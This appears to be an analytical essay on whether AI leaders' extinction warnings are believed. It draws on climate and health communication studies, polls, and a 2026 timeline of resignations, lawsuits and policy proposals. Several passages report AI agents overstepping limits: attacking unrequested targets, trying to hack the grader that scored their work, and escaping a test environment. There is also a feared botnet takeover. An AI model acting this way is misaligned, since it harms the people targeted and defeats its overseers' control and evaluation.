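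In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), John Besley, Aaron McCright and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of research teams with different combinations of partners. People thought worse of a team that included a company, even when it also included a university, a government agency or a charity. If the same applies to the 2023 extinction statement, the executives who signed it could have reduced the trust that the professors brought. However, the cases differ because a company that helps run a study can influence the results, while an executive's signature doesn't change a professor's reasons for signing.

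Cologna and colleagues recommend that scientists be more open about their funding to gain trust, but they didn't test whether this works. Kesselheim's study of doctors suggests that disclosure can lower trust when the funder is a company. Scientists may still be better off disclosing the funding themselves than having a critic reveal it.

People know which result a drug company wants, and they can see just as easily that an AI company benefits from optimism. The medical findings should therefore apply fairly directly to an AI company's promises of cures and growth. The findings are a poor guide to its warnings, because listeners disagree about whether a warning helps or hurts the company.

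### Gloomy and hopeful scientists

Van Eck and van der Meer's *Narratives of hope and concern* (2025) is the climate study closest to a contest between a doomer and an optimist. They showed 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional Professor Wilson. In one version he was "extremely scared" about the future, in another he was confident that people could prevent the worst, and in a third he expressed no feelings. Half the posts included a story about a heat wave in his home town, and half gave statistics.

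| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor's credibility | 5.01 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| How emotionally intense the post was | 4.55 | 3.98 | 3.87 |
| How big a risk climate change is | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Willingness to take action | 4.10 | 3.99 | 4.11 |

Pessimism made the post more intense to read but had no other effect. Van Eck and van der Meer also conclude that a professor should express feelings when telling a personal story and stay neutral when presenting statistics. Their data support only part of this advice. Readers found the optimistic professor more credible than the neutral one when he told a personal story (5.18 against 4.70), but tone made no statistically significant difference to his credibility when he presented statistics.

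Tone did little harm here, but that result may not apply to the AI debate. Both versions of Professor Wilson accepted that climate change was dangerous and differed only about whether people would deal with it, whereas Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the danger from AI exists. Most Americans have also had an opinion on climate change for years, which a single blog post was unlikely to change. Roniger's readers were less familiar with the danger she described, and they found her frightening article about AI less credible than her hopeful one.

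Violent language may hurt a speaker's credibility slightly more than gloomy language does. *War in the Abstract* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated scientific work described with and without war language. War language lowered credibility by 0.28 standard deviations and raised perceived urgency by only 0.07, which could have been chance. It also slightly reduced support for government funding of the work. Speakers who describe AI in terms of races and enemies may lose credibility in a similar way. The finding applies less well to speakers who compare AI to nuclear weapons, since they may mean the comparison literally.

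### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The largest test of gloomy messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024), compared them with ten other approaches. It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these eleven exercises or to a passage from a literary text. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

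| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Gain over the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to home | 2.3 points out of 100 |
| Support for climate policies | Writing to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The gloomy message was the most effective at getting people to share information, but it appeared to reduce tree planting. Three other exercises also appeared to reduce it, including the two that most increased belief and policy support. These exercises took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience before they reached the tree-planting task. The result therefore doesn't establish that gloom discourages effort, but it does show that a message can succeed on one measure and fail on another with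 the same people. The AI experiments could only suggest this because they measured different things.

People might likewise share gloomy warnings about AI more than they are persuaded by them. However, participants in the climate study could pass on something useful, a change of diet that would cut emissions. People frightened of superintelligence have no equivalent advice to give and may just share the fear. The exercises also worked mainly on people who already accepted climate change. Fewer people have a firm opinion about AI extinction, so a larger share of the audience may be open to persuasion.

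Political differences in belief didn't carry over to action, either. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed 51,224 participants from 60 countries. Liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did (by 0.35 standard deviations) and supported climate policies more (by 0.27), but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how many trees the two groups planted. The growing gap between American liberals and conservatives in fear of AI may therefore be a poor guide to who would act on that fear.

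### Alarms that come to nothing

People who warn about AI may lose their audience if nothing happens, and environmental scientists have the same worry. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* gives the example of a paper from about twenty years ago on how climate change would affect biodiversity. The paper drew attention to a neglected threat, but the media presented it with a good deal of hyperbole, which risked "crying wolf". The article argues that scientists may lose just as much credibility by keeping quiet about a threat they consider extreme.

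Weather forecasters have records of false alarms, and studies disagree about whether these make people less likely to act on later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's record of false alarms didn't predict whether they took protective action. People didn't know the record, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Surveys rely on what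 people say they do, and the casualty figures may reflect other differences between places, so neither study is conclusive.

Tornado warnings expire within an hour or so, and people who live through a few storms see some warnings come true. Most extinction warnings, by contrast, have no date, so they can't clearly fail. Nobody would be left to learn from one that came true, so the public can only see extinction warnings that haven't come true, whether or not the danger is real.

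Years without a catastrophe should weaken belief in the danger only slightly. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, spread evenly over the period. If five years pass safely, she can rule out 2.5 of those ten percentage points, and the chance for the remaining 15 years is 7.5 out of 97.5, or about 7.7%. Someone who treats each safe year as a false alarm will stop worrying much sooner than this calculation justifies.

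Speakers can still lose credibility by attaching dates to their promises or warnings. If the compressed century of medical progress that Amodei predicts comes late, patients will notice. People who give warnings can also point to smaller events that fit their predictions, as climate scientists do with heat waves. The Hugging Face incident seems to have worked this way in the dial tests.

### When experts agree and when they don't

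Simply telling people that almost all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change shifts opinion only a little. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 10,527 people. Those told that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates of the level of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own belief in climate change rose by 0.10 at most and their worry by 0.05, and the message had no direct effect on their support for public action.

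No one could truthfully send such a message about AI and extinction. A campaigner could say that about 40% of AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. Some listeners would find that frightening, and others would notice that most of the researchers gave a lower chance. Field's finding that 77% want technical researchers to be concerned sounds more like a consensus, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

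In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), climate scientists and undergraduates agreed more strongly than the other groups with the common assumption that public disagreement among experts damages trust in all of them. These answers are opinions and don't measure the effect itself. Non-experts in the study had less confidence in climate scientists than in other scientists, as the assumption would predict, but they still trusted both groups a great deal after decades of public argument about the climate.

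AI experts can rely less on public trust than climate scientists can. Climate scientists could answer their critics by pointing out that a large majority of their colleagues agreed with them, so the public didn't have to choose between individuals. When Bengio and LeCun contradict each other, people can't decide whom to believe by comparing their competence, because both have won the Turing Award. They have to judge by honesty, conduct and financial interest instead, so these may matter more in arguments about AI than the climate experiments suggest.

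## Disputes over speakers' motives, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, people on every side of the AI debate have responded to each other's predictions by questioning each other's motives. Critics accuse company heads of advertising their products or shutting out rivals. They accuse campaigners of depending on donors who share their fears, and optimists of selling shares. The dispute peaked in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies asked for limits on their own industry.

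### Advertising and shutting out rivals

Critics who dismiss the warnings as hype say executives warn about AI because it makes their products sound powerful. Jacobin called such talk "an aggressive sales pitch". Quartz was gentler, saying that Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also reads as "a positioning statement".

The charge of regulatory capture is that executives issue warnings so that frightened politicians will write rules only large companies can afford. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position and block new competitors". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote David Sacks, now co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, who says Amodei's proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb"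 but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If, for illustration, audits and risk assessments cost any AI company $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion and half the revenue of one that takes in $40 million. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove most safeguards.

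People who want regulation also worry that AI companies will capture it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting Anthropic set the pace for everyone. He points out that the company is "currently winning that AI race", is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a $30 trillion potential market.

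The charges of hype and regulatory capture predict different behaviour. An executive who only wants publicity should keep his warnings vague and resist strict rules, which would hinder sales. One who wants to shut out rivals should ask for specific rules that are expensive for small firms. Critics who switch between the two accusations can explain anything the executive does, so listeners learn nothing about him from the accusations.

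### Donors, shares and products

Critics of the campaigners say that a few rich donors, above all Moskovitz and Tallinn, pay for much of the movement. Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies that fear of AI has become a business. But donors who fear AI look for people who already fear it, so their money probably explains the number of campaigners better than it explains what any one of them believes. Listeners therefore have good reason to discount how many campaigners there are, but less reason to think they are lying. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so strict limits on AI could cost them money.

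Critics of the optimists point to their financial interests. Andreessen's firm profits from investing in technology companies, and Amodei wrote in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), who himself worries about AI's dangers, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". The complaint is fair about the essay Mowshowitz was reviewing, but less fair to Amodei, who argued for the benefits at length in 2024.

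Some optimists can reply that they held their views before they had anything to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up that work. By 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", he was also working on AI's risks. His stake in Anthropic can't have caused hopes and fears that he already had, but it could still have stopped him from giving up the hopes when he had reason to. People with unusually high hopes for AI are also the most likely to start AI companies.

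### What a suspicious motive does to an argument

A speaker's motive changes how much his word counts as evidence, as in the example of the salesman's warning, but it does not refute his reasons. Listeners can often check those without relying on him.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, makes claims of both kinds. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published a detailed report in late August. Readers who distrust Amodei can consult that report, and whether he gains by mentioning the attack has no bearing on whether it happened.

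Amodei then says he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No outsider can verify this, so a listener has to consider how good his judgment is and what he might gain. His other reason, which outsiders can partly check, is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Outsiders can see the new models, but the companies hold much of the evidence about how they built them.

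The same rule applies to the critics. Sacks advises a president who dismisses fears of extinction, so he has a political reason to attack Amodei's plan, but the strength of his argument about fixed costs still depends only on the arithmetic behind it.

### Facts that would separate sincere from strategic warnings

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but sincere and strategic speakers should behave differently in some situations.

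| What to look at | What a sincere speaker would tend to do | What a strategic speaker would tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier statements | Give the warning before it could pay | Start warning when it becomes useful |
| Rules he asks for | Accept rules that hurt his own company most | Prefer costs that rivals can't afford |
| Steps he takes alone | Give up some time or money without a law | Change nothing until everyone has to |
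| Private statements | Tell staff and investors what he tells the public | Reassure investors while alarming the public |
| A bill close to passing | Support it even if the details hurt | Work quietly to weaken it |

Amodei's earlier statements are mixed evidence about his motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage, and he began working on the risks a decade ago. But he has changed his mind about slowing down. He writes that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A critic could answer that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and is ahead now, so a slowdown has become more attractive to it. Because the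 models and Anthropic's position changed over the same three years, the timing alone can't show which of them changed his mind.

Whether an AI company pauses is a popular test of its sincerity, but failing to pause is weak evidence either way. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's answer that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A sincere company that believed this would carry on, as would a cynical one. Smaller sacrifices are better evidence, because a sincere company could bear them and a cynical one would see no point in them.

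### September to December 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September started the episode. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes him as a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first major stage of building a model. Coxon said the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

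The next day Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims. This is hard to read as advertising, since few customers would be drawn to a company whose own safety lead says it lacks such a plan. A determined critic could still say that the warning makes the technology sound powerful.

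Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which is a larger sacrifice than moving to a rival. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks nonetheless suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Messages between Coxon and the companies, or a later reward from one of them, would support that factual claim. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but the short gap is weak evidence of coordination because Amodei could also have hurried to respond to a public scandal about his own company.

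Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Hassabis said "the direction is correct".

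Trump had already said on 11 September that he was concerned about failing to "win AI", not about extinction. He later called the fears a hoax. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of the warnings, "I think this is becoming a panic."

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains their argument that the public agreement the company heads made on 12 September was an illegal deal among competitors. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said the work need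 not wait for one.

The subscribers took the danger seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They also didn't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Like many Americans in the polls, Rowley shared the executives' stated fear but didn't trust them to deal with it.

In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a closed test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen noted that no law or real enforcement had followed.

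OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then raised doubts about how it treated the people who checked its safety. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, a week before the company's public statement. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the two sides give incompatible accounts:

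| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they lose their jobs? | A "breach of trust": they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| What had they done? | The company gave no details | Korbak says the stated reason was how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job |
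| Was it about safety? | No, and not about "speaking out" either | They fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement |

The public can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. If the researchers' account is right, the dismissals count against OpenAI's sincerity, because Altman had promised only weeks earlier to give outside evaluators close access, and Amodei had used METR as his example. If OpenAI's account is right, the company was enforcing a rule that any business might have. The dismissals are also weaker evidence of the researchers' sincerity than resignations would be, because the researchers didn't choose to leave and have reason to resent the company.

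Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by 24 October politicians in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a "monumental political liability". This was not necessarily a judgment on Amodei's honesty, since a politician could believe everything he said and still not want to appear beside him.

On 12 November, four nonprofit campaign groups announced a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The suit asked a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). As evidence, the groups cited cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from the companies and their heads that the technology could someday destroy humanity.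 They complained that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

Within two months, plaintiffs had used company heads' statements first as evidence of an illegal agreement and then as evidence of a known danger. The company heads spoke again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, and must have expected lawyers to quote them. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The legal risk makes these warnings slightly better evidence of sincerity than the September warnings, though a failed lawsuit would cost a large company little.

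Amodei made the most specific proposals. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits, and evaluators inside the companies, and suggested giving the government power to block the training or release of models. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. An executive who warned only for publicity would have little reason to ask for any of this, so the proposals are evidence against the charge that the warnings are hype.

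The plan's provisions are less clear evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks's point about fixed costs applies to the audits and risk assessments but not to the waiting period, which would most delay the company whose models are best at AI research and wouldn't affect a startup that has no such model. But if every leading company waits equally long, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic could therefore accept the delay and keep its lead, so the plan can't show whether Amodei is more worried about AI or about his rivals.

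Events inside the companies are more revealing. VandeHei and Allen say that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. If staff say the same things in private, the public warnings are probably not just a performance. A cynical company would avoid a small sacrifice like the six-week delay, but companies also delay products for technical reasons, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the cause.

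### Whether Americans thought the warnings were sincere

In the Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). SmarterArticles reports that about half thought the leaders believed their warnings. Only a minority therefore dismissed the warnings as hype, at least in the days just after Amodei's essay.

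Two weeks later 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two polls reached similar people, at least a fifth of Americans must have distrusted the leaders while believing their warnings were sincere.

The poll supports a narrower conclusion than Landymore's claim that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", because someone can think Amodei is sincere but mistaken. The poll also predates the lawsuits, the dismissals and Sacks's suggestion that Coxon's resignation was orchestrated. Nobody appears to have repeated the question since, so the poll can't show whether the attacks on the speakers' motives worked.

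### Polls before and after the warnings

Quinnipiac has asked the same question three times, most recently in the poll it released on 30 September, after the first wave of warnings.

| When Quinnipiac asked | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

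The 11-point rise in the share expecting harm came before the autumn. The Quinnipiac University Poll in March had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's margin was similar, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the apparent two-point fall could be a real rise of nearly three points. A large rise is very unlikely.

However, the question was about day-to-day life, so someone could have become much more afraid of extinction in September and still said that AI did them more good than harm. Quinnipiac didn't publish an earlier figure for its question about human survival, so its 73% can't show a change.

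Fear rose in other polling series. YouGov reported after its poll of 18 to 21 September that concerns were "rising quickly", and the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity was 19 points higher that month than in 2023. SmarterArticles says the September warnings "did move the numbers", but it relies on the Politico poll and gives no earlier result for that poll's question about AI destroying humanity. Its nearest comparison is a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of October 2025, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Politico's figure was ten points higher, but the difference in wording could account for the whole gap.

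SmarterArticles also argues that the warnings didn't change what people did. One of its main examples is a march past AI companies' offices in London, which drew around 300 people and was the largest AI safety protest yet. But the march took place in February, so its turnout can't show how people responded to the September warnings.

Even a perfect series of polls couldn't isolate the effect of the speakers. Between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, Americans could have heard about the Hugging Face attack, METR's report, Coxon, Amodei, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, Trump's denials and the second escape. A rise in fear could come from any of these. Fear could also stay level because large effects cancelled out, for example if the attack frightened Democrats while Trump reassured Republicans.

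More frequent polling would help only a little, because the incidents and the warnings were linked. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for speaking out, and his essay told more people about it. Readers who became worried may have been persuaded by his reputation or by learning what the agents had done. Only random assignment could separate these two effects, and the summer dial tests also lacked it.

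### What the midterm votes can show

Democrats won back control of Congress in November, and Swenson says they stressed the need to regulate AI. Both industry and pro-safety campaign groups had spent money on the election. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

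A campaign group's record depends heavily on which candidates it chose. A group that backs mostly Democrats will look successful in an election that favours them, even if its advertisements persuade nobody, and one that backs likely winners will look successful in any year. A fairer test would compare the candidates each group supported with similar candidates in similar districts who received no such help. Ballot measures are better evidence of opinion because voters answer a single question instead of choosing between two people who disagree on many issues.

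Votes are even weaker evidence of whom people believed, since few voters rank AI among their most important issues. Those who did vote because of AI may have been thinking about jobs, electricity bills or their children's chatbots, and may never have heard of Coxon or Amodei. The result does make it more likely that the company heads will be tested on their call for binding limits. If the new Congress takes up a bill after January, they will have to support it, oppose it or try to change it.
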